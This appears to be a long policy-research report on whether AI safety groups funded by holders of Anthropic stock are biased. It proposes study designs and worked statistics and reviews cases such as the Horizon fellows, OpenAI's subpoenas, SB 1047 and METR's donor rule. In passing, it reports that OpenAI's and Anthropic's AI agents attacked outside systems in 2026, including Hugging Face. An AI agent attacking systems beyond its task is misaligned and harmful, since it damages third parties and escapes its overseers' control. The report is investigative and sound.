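A panel would decide whether each proposal was likely to raise or lower Anthropic's value before reading any group's response. The panel should be able to answer "unclear", as it probably would for licensing. Other people would then read the responses with names, letterheads and dates removed, and record whether each one supported the proposal, opposed it or took no position. Silence should be recorded separately, because a group might react to financial pressure by avoiding a subject.

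Readers will often disagree. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students sorted 40 statements into opposing, neutral and supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. A language model did about as well as the individual students, so a model could handle most of the work if people checked a sample. (A study of Anthropic's influence probably shouldn't rely on Claude alone for this.)

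*The As-If Machine* (2026) shows how to check a model's coding against human coding. The researchers fixed the coding instructions, and then two people and a model independently coded the same 200 responses. Some of the 200 were chosen using the model's earlier labels, which can make the model look more accurate than it is, so the researchers also reported the agreement on 100 responses drawn at random.

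Few groups publish ratings of AI companies, so a study of the ratings would be closer to a case study than a statistical test. Researchers could measure how far each group rates Anthropic above or below OpenAI, then compare the results for groups with financial ties to the results for groups without them.

#### Measuring exposure

The simplest measure of exposure is the share of a group's budget that comes from holders of a lab's stock. Suppose a group gets $3 million of its $10 million budget from a foundation with 70% of its assets in one lab's stock. Its exposure by this measure is 30%, but only 21% of its budget depends on the share price. The study should report both figures, because the 30% is more relevant if the group fears annoying its funder, and the 21% if it fears a fall in the stock.

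Studies should measure a group's exposure using the years before the shock, since a funder might change its grants in response to what the group says. They should average it over several years, because a group's income can vary as widely from year to year as Redwood Research's did.

Undisclosed money is a bigger problem. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), which Joe Bak-Coleman co-wrote, suggests that journals may need to audit past research for undisclosed competing interests. Researchers studying safety groups would need a similar audit, perhaps using donor lists that the groups share in confidence.

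Errors of this kind would usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose stock shifts exposed groups' positions by 10 points, but 5 of the 25 groups classed as unexposed are just as exposed. The measured difference would then average 8 points. If the readers also misclassified one position in ten in each direction, it would average 6.4 points.

#### Choosing the shocks

An obvious date to test is early 2025, when Moskovitz and Tuna's stock was transferred to a nonprofit. The transfer may have changed little for their grantees, because the couple were already funding those groups out of a fortune that included the stock. The grantees also may not have known about the transfer at the time, in which case it could have affected them only through the funder's decisions. A study should therefore also test the date when grantees could first have learned of it.

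The November 2026 IPO was a much larger and more public event, but it was widely expected. Pollard described nonprofits as already preparing to expand, so any effect of hoping for donations probably began before the shares started trading. The effect of actual gifts would come later, once employees can donate most of their stock. The IPO also leaves few groups for comparison, because nearly every safety group now has prospective exposure.

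In August 2026, OpenAI announced grants for outside research on AI's economic and social effects. These grants could allow a neater test of a related question, whether cash from a lab affects how recipients write about it. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) names the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative among the recipients. *PPI in Semafor* (2026), published by the Progressive Policy Institute, which also received a grant, gives the total as $1 million for 14 projects, plus up to $1 million in credits. If OpenAI released the names of the unsuccessful applicants, researchers could compare how they and the recipients wrote about the company afterward. The comparison would not test the effect of stock, and the average of about $71,000 per project may be too small to have much effect on a large think tank.

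#### Comparing Anthropic with its rivals

The study should also test whether exposed groups treat Anthropic more gently than OpenAI for similar conduct. Both companies' models attacked outside systems in 2026, so researchers could compare how harshly each group described each company's incidents. A group that becomes more worried about AI in general would probably criticize both companies more, so the comparison would remove most of that change but preserve any favoritism toward Anthropic.

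### Why a small effect would be missed

The basic statistical method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in exposed groups with the change in unexposed groups over the same period. In an invented example, 15 exposed and 25 unexposed groups each take 12 positions before a shock and 12 after it. Researchers record how often the groups agree with Anthropic.

The last two columns of the table show the variance of each percentage, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. For a proportion *p* based on *n* positions, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

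| Groups | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 exposed (180 positions each time) | 60% | 70% | +10 points | 0.001333 | 0.001167 |
| 25 unexposed (300 positions each time) | 50% | 58% | +8 points | 0.000833 | 0.000812 |

The difference-in-differences is 10 − 8 = 2 points. If every position is independent of the others, the four variances add up to 0.004145, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.0644, or 6.44 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 12.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a shift of 10.6 points away from Anthropic to one of 14.6 points toward it.

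The 2 points amount to fewer than four of the exposed groups' 180 later positions. If the true effect were 2 points, a study of this size would find a statistically significant result about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no effect. The true effect would have to be about 18 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

So a result like this wouldn't clear the safety groups. It is about twice as likely if stock has no effect as if stock shifts positions by 10 points, which is weak evidence against a large effect. It doesn't distinguish no effect from an effect of 4 points, because the estimate is exactly halfway between them.

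Effects this small are realistic. *Hall of Mirrors* found an effect on similarity of wording of 6.1% of a standard deviation, and could barely detect it with tens of thousands of comparisons. An effect of that size would correspond to roughly 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no position, although similar wording is not the same as agreement.

Collecting more positions would narrow the margin, but not enough. A margin of 2 points would require about 40 times as many positions, or nearly 480 per group in each period. A margin of 5 points would require about 76 per group in each period. An active group might supply 76 if the researchers counted its position on every provision of every bill separately, but those positions wouldn't be independent, because a group that likes one part of a bill will often like the rest.

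Even the 12 positions in the example are unlikely to be independent. A group's permanent leanings cancel out, because the same group appears before and after, but a new policy director could shift many of its positions at once. If a group's positions in the same period had a correlation of just 0.1, the margin would rise from 12.6 to about 18 points. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would also widen the margin to about 18 points, even if all the positions were independent, assuming as many positions on OpenAI as on Anthropic and similar percentages.

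The small number of funders is probably the worst problem. Fifteen exposed groups might depend on only two or three people who bought Anthropic stock. If Coefficient changed its strategy for a reason unrelated to the stock, many of those groups could shift together, which would look just like an effect of the stock. Collecting more positions from the same groups wouldn't fix this.

Researchers might try different shocks, policies and measures until they found a significant result. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is about 64%. Researchers should publicly name their main test before they collect the data, especially since critics and defenders of the safety groups would each like a particular answer.

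### Other explanations for a difference

Even if the study found that exposed groups moved toward Anthropic, that wouldn't by itself establish capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued the same about rules that match one group's preferences.

The most obvious alternative explanation is shared beliefs, which could account for both a funder's shares and its grants. Comparing each group with itself over time removes any constant difference in belief, but not differences in how groups with different beliefs react to the same news. For example, when a more capable model comes out, Anthropic and the groups that share its worries might all call for stricter rules while other groups ignore the release.

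People can side with Anthropic without owning its stock. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, reported that political donors on OpenAI's staff had lined up with Anthropic, a direct competitor, though they presumably had more to gain from OpenAI's success. To separate the effect of the holdings from that of existing views, researchers could match each exposed group with an unexposed one that held similar views before the stock existed. They could also check whether the two groups' views were already diverging before the shock. Good matches may be scarce, because people who shared those views often shared funders too.

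Staff moves are harder to handle. If a researcher leaves a safety group for Anthropic, former colleagues may become friendlier to the company for personal reasons. Recording the date of each move would help separate this from the effect of stock. But if people moved partly because the stock made Anthropic jobs lucrative, the moves are part of the stock's effect. Adjusting for them would remove that part, so a study should report its results with and without the adjustment.

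New evidence about risk could confound a study of version 2 (stock makes groups exaggerate the danger). Even if the warnings get louder as Anthropic grows, as Bass claims, better models could be causing both, because they make the company more valuable and also give people more reason to be afraid.

A fall in the share price is a better test. Anthropic's shares fell steeply soon after the IPO, and its models presumably did not become any safer. If Bass is right, a lasting fall should eventually make the groups that depend on the stock quieter than other groups. The effect would take a year or more to detect, because most of the groups that depend on the stock were still spending money they had already received.

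In a study that measured how much the groups agree with Anthropic, a change in the company's position could also look like a change in theirs. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, groups that had wanted one for years came to agree with him more without changing their own positions. Comparing the groups' positions with a fixed list of policies would avoid this mistake.

### Documents that would settle more than statistics

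A few internal documents could be more informative than the whole study. Bertrand and colleagues supplement their statistics with cases, many of which rest on letters, emails and files that became public through leaks, lawsuits or journalism. Some of these documents show influence directly.

The most useful records would show which grants a funder declined or ended, and why. Peabody Coal stopped its regular donations to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, after the branch criticized fossil fuels in comments to a federal agency. By the NAACP's account, the company explained, "We only give money to our friends." A similar message from a funder with Anthropic stock would be strong evidence for version 3, and perhaps for version 1 if other grantees heard about it. Records of declined applications would also show whether critics of Anthropic had applied.

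A funder's internal case for each grant could show what it hoped to gain. The Mobil Foundation's 1994 budget had a section headed "Benefits to Mobil" for most grants. In one entry, the foundation wrote that a marine scientist's findings were generally supportive of the oil industry and could influence regulations in the industry's favor. If Coefficient's staff never mentioned the value of Anthropic stock in their grant files, that would be fairly good evidence that they weren't trying to protect it.

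Drafts and their editing histories can show who wrote or removed a passage. When several nonprofits testified in favor of a bailout for FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt Ohio power company, metadata in their testimony files showed that a company lobbyist had created them all. For a safety group, the key evidence would be a draft report on an Anthropic model containing a criticism that was later removed, and a record of why it was removed. Authors also cut criticisms for good reasons, such as learning that a criticism was wrong.

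Correspondence between funders and grantees would help explain such changes. Emails showed that Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer had suggested website content for an anti-obesity group the company funded and edited the group's mission statement. An email asking a safety group to go easy on Anthropic would be just as damaging, as would one asking it to sound more alarmed so that Congress would pass a rule that startups couldn't meet.

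These cases became well known because the documents were damning, so they don't show how common such behavior is. A fair investigation of safety groups would examine all of their grant files or a random sample. Documents that an AI company demands by subpoena, as OpenAI did in 2025, would be a poor substitute.

Even complete files would miss most self-censorship and motivated reasoning. For those, a weak statistical study may be the best evidence available.

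### Results that would count for or against each version

| Version of the charge | Would count for it | Would count against it | Would count for neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stock makes groups lenient | After their exposure rises, exposed groups become gentler on Anthropic but not on OpenAI for similar conduct, and groups with the same earlier views but no exposure do not. Or a draft shows that a group cut a valid criticism to please a funder. | A study with a margin of a few points finds no such shift, and complete funder files show no pressure. | A 2-point difference with a 12.6-point margin. One harsh or mild report. Support for transparency rules. |
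| 2. Stock makes groups exaggerate the danger | Exposed groups become more alarmed than the evidence warrants and favor rules that burden startups more than Anthropic. Or funder emails discuss keeping out competitors. | Exposed groups oppose rules that would help Anthropic against startups, or stay just as alarmed after a long fall in the stock cuts their budgets. | Warnings and the share price rise together as models improve. |
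| 3. Funders select which groups survive | Among applicants that blind reviewers rate equally, funders with the stock reject Anthropic's critics more often than funders without it do. | Funders with the stock support those critics as often as other funders do, and the critics grow as fast as similar groups. | No group changes its positions. Or critics of Anthropic struggle to get money from every kind of funder. |
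| 4. Honest groups still cannot count as independent | Full records show ties that would give a reasonable, informed outsider materially less trust in an assessment. | Full records show no such ties, or informed outsiders trust the assessment just as much after learning of them. | Any finding about whether the stock changed what a group said. |

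## Whether the charges have cost safety groups credibility

There is plenty of evidence that critics accuse safety groups of capture, but less evidence that people believe the charge or that it has changed any law. Critics can repeat the charge for years without persuading anyone, and even a legislator who believes it may vote the same way regardless, so neither effect can be inferred from how often the charge is made.

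### Politico's report on the Horizon fellows

The charge reached a wide Washington audience in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a license before working on advanced AI.

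Politico then connected Open Philanthropy to the labs. Dustin Moskovitz, its main funder, had invested in Anthropic, and one of its program officers sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared licensing would entrench a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. She also thought talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as spreading misinformation.

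Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the group had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, and that its funders and grantees were not after money. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller developers. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy, and he later gave the stock to a nonprofit. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said the program valued ideological diversity.

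One problem for the licensing theory was that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". If a licensing law would have enriched Anthropic, Clark was arguing against the company's interest.

Politico established that the ties existed, but offered little evidence that anyone in Congress trusted the fellows less. Several offices defended their fellows, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full time. Blumenthal's spokesperson, however, would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said the fellow in his office had little to do with AI policy. These guarded answers suggest the connection was awkward for the offices, but they could have wanted to avoid bad press without doubting the fellows' advice.

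### OpenAI's subpoenas

By 2025 the suspicion had shifted to different donors. While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, OpenAI demanded documents from nonprofits that had criticized the plan. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received these demands.

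One of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed was the Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies and whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes two 15-page subpoenas, one for the group and one for Johnston personally. OpenAI wanted to know every source of the group's money, and when and how much each donor gave. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk, but that Musk would have had to be "very thrifty about it", since the group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before.

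Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, said the company wanted to know who was funding its opponents and whether they were coordinating. Encode, for example, had filed a brief against the restructuring in Musk's case. A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying critics who appear independent. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its documents about SB 53, the California safety law, which had no obvious connection to Musk. According to Field, a judge who had allowed some of this inquiry said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for.

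The subpoenas were a burden for groups this small. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute. Encode, which had three employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted that week would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

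These losses could have happened even if no one believed that Musk was secretly paying the groups. An insurer who thought the accusation was absurd would still worry about the legal bills. The subpoenas may have won the groups some sympathy, since Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly criticized OpenAI's use of them. But Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, another subpoena recipient, complained that people were discussing subpoenas when they should have been discussing what would happen to OpenAI's charitable assets.

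### The campaign of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. According to The Daily Wire, he had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because Anthropic was known for safety. He said he didn't want to take part in a rush to build AI systems that improve themselves. His posts about resigning drew 173 million views within weeks. Soon afterward, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and named METR as an example for outside evaluators to follow.

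Critics then attacked the funding behind the warnings. On 17 September, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) reported in the conservative Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that publicize AI's dangers. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) appeared four days later. Much like Bass, it describes a self-reinforcing system in which subsidized journalism about AI's dangers creates demand for evaluators, and investors in the labs support the institutions that assess those labs.

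Investments are a small part of the foundation's case, though. Much of the article is about people who worked on online disinformation and have moved into AI, and it also objects to the views of METR's chief executive on open borders. A reader might have come to distrust METR because of those views, so even if someone had measured a loss of trust, it would be hard to attribute it to the stock in particular.

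Some of what the critics described was real. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported in October that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the safety movement was funding coverage of AI. Such spending makes the charge easier to believe, even if every article it funds is accurate.

#### Who was behind it

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to trace the campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including criticism of METR and the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". All nine spiked right after Coxon resigned.

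Johnston concluded that much of the posting came from an overlapping set of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives working for them. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the political group Innovation Council Action, among others. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Innovation Council Action had David Sacks's approval and planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterms.

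The analysis is good evidence that people with industry ties took part in the campaign, but weaker evidence that they drove it. Johnston searched for attacks and then asked who had made them, so his collection can't show what share of all the discussion about safety groups was hostile. The accounts could also have reacted independently to the same news that week, and Amodei had just given them a reason to write about METR. Johnston also found many posts by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who consider safety fears industry hype. Another critic, the writer Alex Shultz, is also hard to describe as an industry ally. The day after the shares began trading, he complained in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026) that the IPO had enriched effective altruists who think they know better than everyone else where their money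 should go.

Johnston's own position deserves the same scrutiny. He published the analysis in Model Republic, a publication linked to the Midas Project, and he had a quarrel with OpenAI after the subpoenas. The group says on its donation page, *The Midas Project*, that it accepts no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and no contributions from their leaders, but this rule doesn't cover investors. Johnston once wrote on the fundraising site Manifund that the group's largest institutional grant so far was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. The Midas Project has therefore had some indirect exposure to Anthropic stock, although the grant was small and the group's budget may be very different now.

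Two months later, a second Model Republic investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026), found better evidence that somebody had paid for some of the online attacks. Philip Dowdell traced shortened links posted by more than 80 influencers to a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays people for the clicks or sign-ups they generate. He counted at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, some of which promoted attacks on "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other posts promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action.

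However, most of these campaigns weren't about safety groups. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. The spending also shows only how much the sponsors wanted to persuade people, who may have ignored the messages. But it does weaken the critics' claim to be disinterested. Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz all have large financial interests in AI companies, which is a clearer conflict of interest than any that critics have documented about METR.

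### How people react when they learn who paid

"A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures" (2012) reports the best-known experiment on disclosed funding. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied, a little over half of those invited. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

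Doctors were more skeptical of otherwise identical trials when the summary named a company as the funder. Compared with naming no funder, naming a company lowered the odds that a doctor would rate the trial as highly rigorous by 37%, the odds of confidence in the results by 29%, and the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug by 32%. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug without knowing the funder, about 40% would do so if told a company had paid for the trial. The odds of being willing to prescribe were 48% lower with company funding than with NIH funding, which would mean a drop from half the doctors to about 34%.

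Doctors' distrust of the funder lowered their confidence in good trials about as much as in bad ones, so honest and careful researchers lost trust too. But a trial's quality mattered more than its funder. Raising a trial from medium to high rigor roughly tripled the odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug. A safety group with an awkward donor might therefore regain a good deal of trust by doing careful work, if its audience can recognize it.

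Experts who read a whole paper may hardly react to its funding. In a 2019 trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues gave some peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures and withheld them from others. Across about 3,000 reviews, the average quality score was 2.74 out of 5 with the disclosures and 2.70 without them, a difference easily explained by chance. The reviewers might have been overconfident in their ability to spot bias, but they also had much more information than a summary provides.

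For policy research, the closest experiment is probably Carey Doberstein's "Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?" (2017). Doberstein showed Canadian civil servants summaries of policy research and randomly switched the organizations named as authors. The civil servants found the same content substantially more credible when it was attributed to academics than when it was attributed to a think tank or an advocacy group. Safety groups may therefore start at a disadvantage with officials before anyone mentions their donors. But Doberstein did not test the effect of funding, and no experiment seems to have tested how people react to the finances of an AI safety group.

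#### Why the medical results transfer only partly

In Kesselheim's study, a company funded the drug research, and every doctor could tell which way that would bias the results. METR's link to Anthropic stock passes through donors and may be worth very little to METR. People who learn about such a weak link might discount METR's work less than the doctors discounted company-funded trials, but they might discount it just as much if they hear only that "Anthropic money" is behind it.

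It is also unclear which findings they would discount. A doctor knows that a drug company wants good news about its drug, but the charges against safety groups could suggest bias in either direction. A legislator who has heard Kevin Bass's charge might distrust METR when it calls an Anthropic model safe, while one who has heard David Sacks might distrust it when it calls the model dangerous. If the two reactions are equally common, a survey could find no change in METR's average credibility even though many people had become more suspicious.

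The doctors read a neutral disclosure and no one urged them to be angry about it, whereas safety groups face a political campaign, which they and their allies answer. Partisans may believe whatever their own side says about METR, so the charge could persuade mostly people who already opposed regulation. In that case, it would turn away few people the groups could have won over.

An experiment could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether the charges reduce trust in safety groups. Researchers could give people a summary of a METR review, randomly varying whether it mentions the donors' Anthropic stock, whether METR's reply follows, and whether the review's conclusion is reassuring or alarming. They would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust from 50% to 40% between two versions. Recruiting that many people would be easy among the general public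 but much harder among congressional staff, whose opinions matter more here.

### What the autumn polls measured

Polls from the autumn of 2026 measured attitudes to AI itself, so they are poor evidence on whether people believed the charge. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had over the previous year.

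People evidently kept worrying about AI despite the campaign against the safety groups. That doesn't show that they trusted the groups, since many had probably never heard of METR and could have got their worries from Coxon, the heads of the labs or their own jobs. A study that Zeff described in 2025 found that voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about the catastrophes that most safety groups focus on.

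Hostility to AI might make the charge more damaging. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the industry's political committees changed tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. People who dislike AI companies would presumably think less of a watchdog if they learned that its donors had grown rich from an AI company. Public alarm about AI and distrust of safety groups could therefore have risen together. To find out, pollsters would have to ask whether people had heard of a particular group, whether they trusted it, and whether they knew anything about its funding, and they would need to have asked the same questions before September.

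### Gray Swan and the veto of SB 1047

The best-documented case of a financial conflict becoming an issue in a legislative fight was in 2024, over California's SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that develop large AI systems to publish safety protocols and submit them to outside audits. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, co-sponsored the bill.

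In July, the technology publication Pirate Wires (2024) revealed that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had launched publicly that week. Gray Swan's safety tools seemed well suited to producing the kind of data audits would require. Friedman, the article's author, added that the Center had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

By Thompson's definition this was a conflict of interest, and a more direct one than most in the dispute over Anthropic stock, because Hendrycks personally owned part of a company that might profit from a bill his organization was promoting. Gray Swan replied that it was not an auditing company and would not become one, and that its business model didn't depend on the bill. But a law requiring audits could still have increased demand for testing tools. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, Hendrycks gave up his whole stake and stayed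 on as an unpaid adviser.

The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, put the value of the stake at about $20 million, though any valuation of such a new company is uncertain. It blamed "trolls" for presenting the stake as a conflict of interest. Those critics had a point, but someone promoting the bill to get rich would have been unlikely to give up the stake while the bill still had a good chance of becoming law.

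The California Assembly passed the bill in late August, about six weeks after the article appeared, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The Decoder reported that he also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions. None of his reasons concerned the finances of Hendrycks or anyone else.

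Mowshowitz thought Newsom hadn't given his real reasons for the veto. He pointed out that a bill covering more models would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He thought the likelier explanations were concern about the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's hopes of becoming president. He didn't list Hendrycks's stake either. Fortune (2024) described fierce opposition from Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, among others, and some venture capital firms had spread a rumor that the bill would send startup founders to jail. With so much else working against the bill, no one could tell whether the Gray Swan story slightly reduced its support.

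Hendrycks had also divested well before Newsom made his decision. The case is therefore equally consistent with prompt divestment limiting the damage and with the conflict never having mattered. It provides little evidence about what happens when the conflict remains, as it does for any group whose donors keep their Anthropic shares.

Safety groups kept a role in California politics after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to a press release from the California State Senate, he convened a working group on frontier models that same month. A year later he signed SB 53, which Encode had helped promote. It turned the labs' voluntary safety commitments into law. SB 53 requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have, had Anthropic's support, and met less resistance from the industry. These seem better explanations for the bills' different outcomes than the charges over Gray Swan.

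### Officials who have cited the funding

No legislator or official appears to have publicly cited donors' Anthropic stock as a reason to reject a safety group's advice. The nearest example is probably Sacks, who in November 2025, while advising President Trump on AI, attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) traced most of that money to the effective altruism movement. Sacks used the funding as an argument, but he opposed most AI regulation anyway, so the charge seems unlikely to have changed his mind.

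The same may be true of the White House in September 2026. Johnston noticed that it had reposted a Pentagon account's message calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time that Trump described fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax. This shows that hostility to the safety movement had reached the top of the government, but not that financial records persuaded anyone there.

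Members of Congress have questioned safety groups, mostly on grounds other than stock holdings. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST, the federal standards agency, about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and asked how NIST would choose whom to fund. The letter came two months after Politico's report, but it concerned the quality of the research, and the committee had a Horizon fellow of its own. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department about foreign influence on American AI policy and singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, because it was British.

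Most lost credibility would leave no public record. A staff member who had read the Washington Examiner might not invite METR to a briefing, and would have no reason to record why. Interviews with staff who handle AI policy would be more useful than a search for public statements, especially if the interviewer mentioned money only after asking which groups they had stopped consulting.

### Why new laws don't show that the charge was harmless

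Governments kept adopting measures that safety groups had wanted. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's RAISE Act, which requires published safety frameworks and prompt reports of serious incidents, takes effect in January 2027. In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws.

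On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, several AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Defenders can't cite the state laws as proof that nobody listened to the critics, because Illinois acted two months before the September campaign and New York's law was older still. The White House commitments came after the campaign, but by then the heads of several labs were asking for slower development and Amodei wanted evaluators inside the labs. The administration could have been agreeing with the companies while ignoring the nonprofits.

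Even a run of successes after the campaign would be weak evidence that the charge did no harm. Suppose the charge lowers a typical safety bill's chance of passing from 60% to 50%, which would be a serious loss. Three bills would still all pass 12.5% of the time, compared with 21.6% if the charge did no harm, so that result would favor the no-harm explanation by less than two to one. A count of passed bills also wouldn't show whether legislators had weakened those bills or decided not to introduce others.

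The outside audits are a more direct test. If the companies hire accounting firms and pass over METR and similar groups, or if the minimum standards due in January 2027 exclude evaluators because of their donors, the charge may have lost the groups a role in a system they helped create. The reasons would still need checking, because METR has a small staff and might not want to work as a paid auditor.

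## What accused groups have done to answer the charge

METR's most direct answer to its critics has been to turn down donations. Its *Why donate?* page rules out gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The rule will matter more from spring 2027, when Anthropic's staff can give away most of their stock.

### METR's rule on donors

METR's policy on donations used to be looser. In a 2025 fundraising post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The post can be dated because a reply congratulated METR on the Audacious Project grant it had won "last year", meaning 2024. In November 2025, METR asked for donations in its *Progress Report* (2025) without mentioning any restriction, which is slight evidence that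 the stricter rule came in 2026. METR's website gives no date for the rule, so it may or may not have been a response to the September campaign.

The rule could be expensive for METR. Barnes had written that METR competes with the labs for researchers and that fundraising limits its hiring. The progress report said that each of METR's three main lines of research could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. Under the earlier limit, lab employees could have supplied nearly half of that. An organization that wanted to share in Anthropic's success would hardly have given up this money just as the employees became rich.

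But the rule applies to employees, not investors, so METR can still take money from early backers of Anthropic such as Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Someone who resigned from Anthropic and kept their shares could apparently donate too. The rule does bar an employee from recommending a grant to METR from a donor-advised fund, because it includes the words "at the direction of."

It would be impractical for METR to refuse every donor who invests in AI companies. The Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts also support METR, and endowments of that size almost certainly own some Google shares. METR could instead refuse donors who have more than, say, a tenth of their wealth in one lab. It would then have to ask its donors what they own, and it might lose Tallinn's funding.

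METR also relies partly on donors to follow the rule. It sends most of them to the donation platform Every.org, where the *METR* page repeats the notice. Every.org passes gifts on in batches, so METR may struggle to check where each donor works.

The rule does nothing about version 3 of the charge, that funders select which groups survive, and could make the problem worse. If METR refuses employees' money and friendlier groups accept it, those groups will grow faster.

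### Whether free tokens are a payment

METR takes no cash from labs, but it uses their models for free. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, gives the best figure for what this is worth. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in free credits. That is 8% of the $5 million METR wanted for a year of one of its main lines of research.

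The case against calling this a payment is fairly good. The investigators needed the credits because they used a model to read most of the material, which included more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR couldn't have spent the credits on salaries or rent, and the credits probably cost OpenAI much less than $400,000 to provide.

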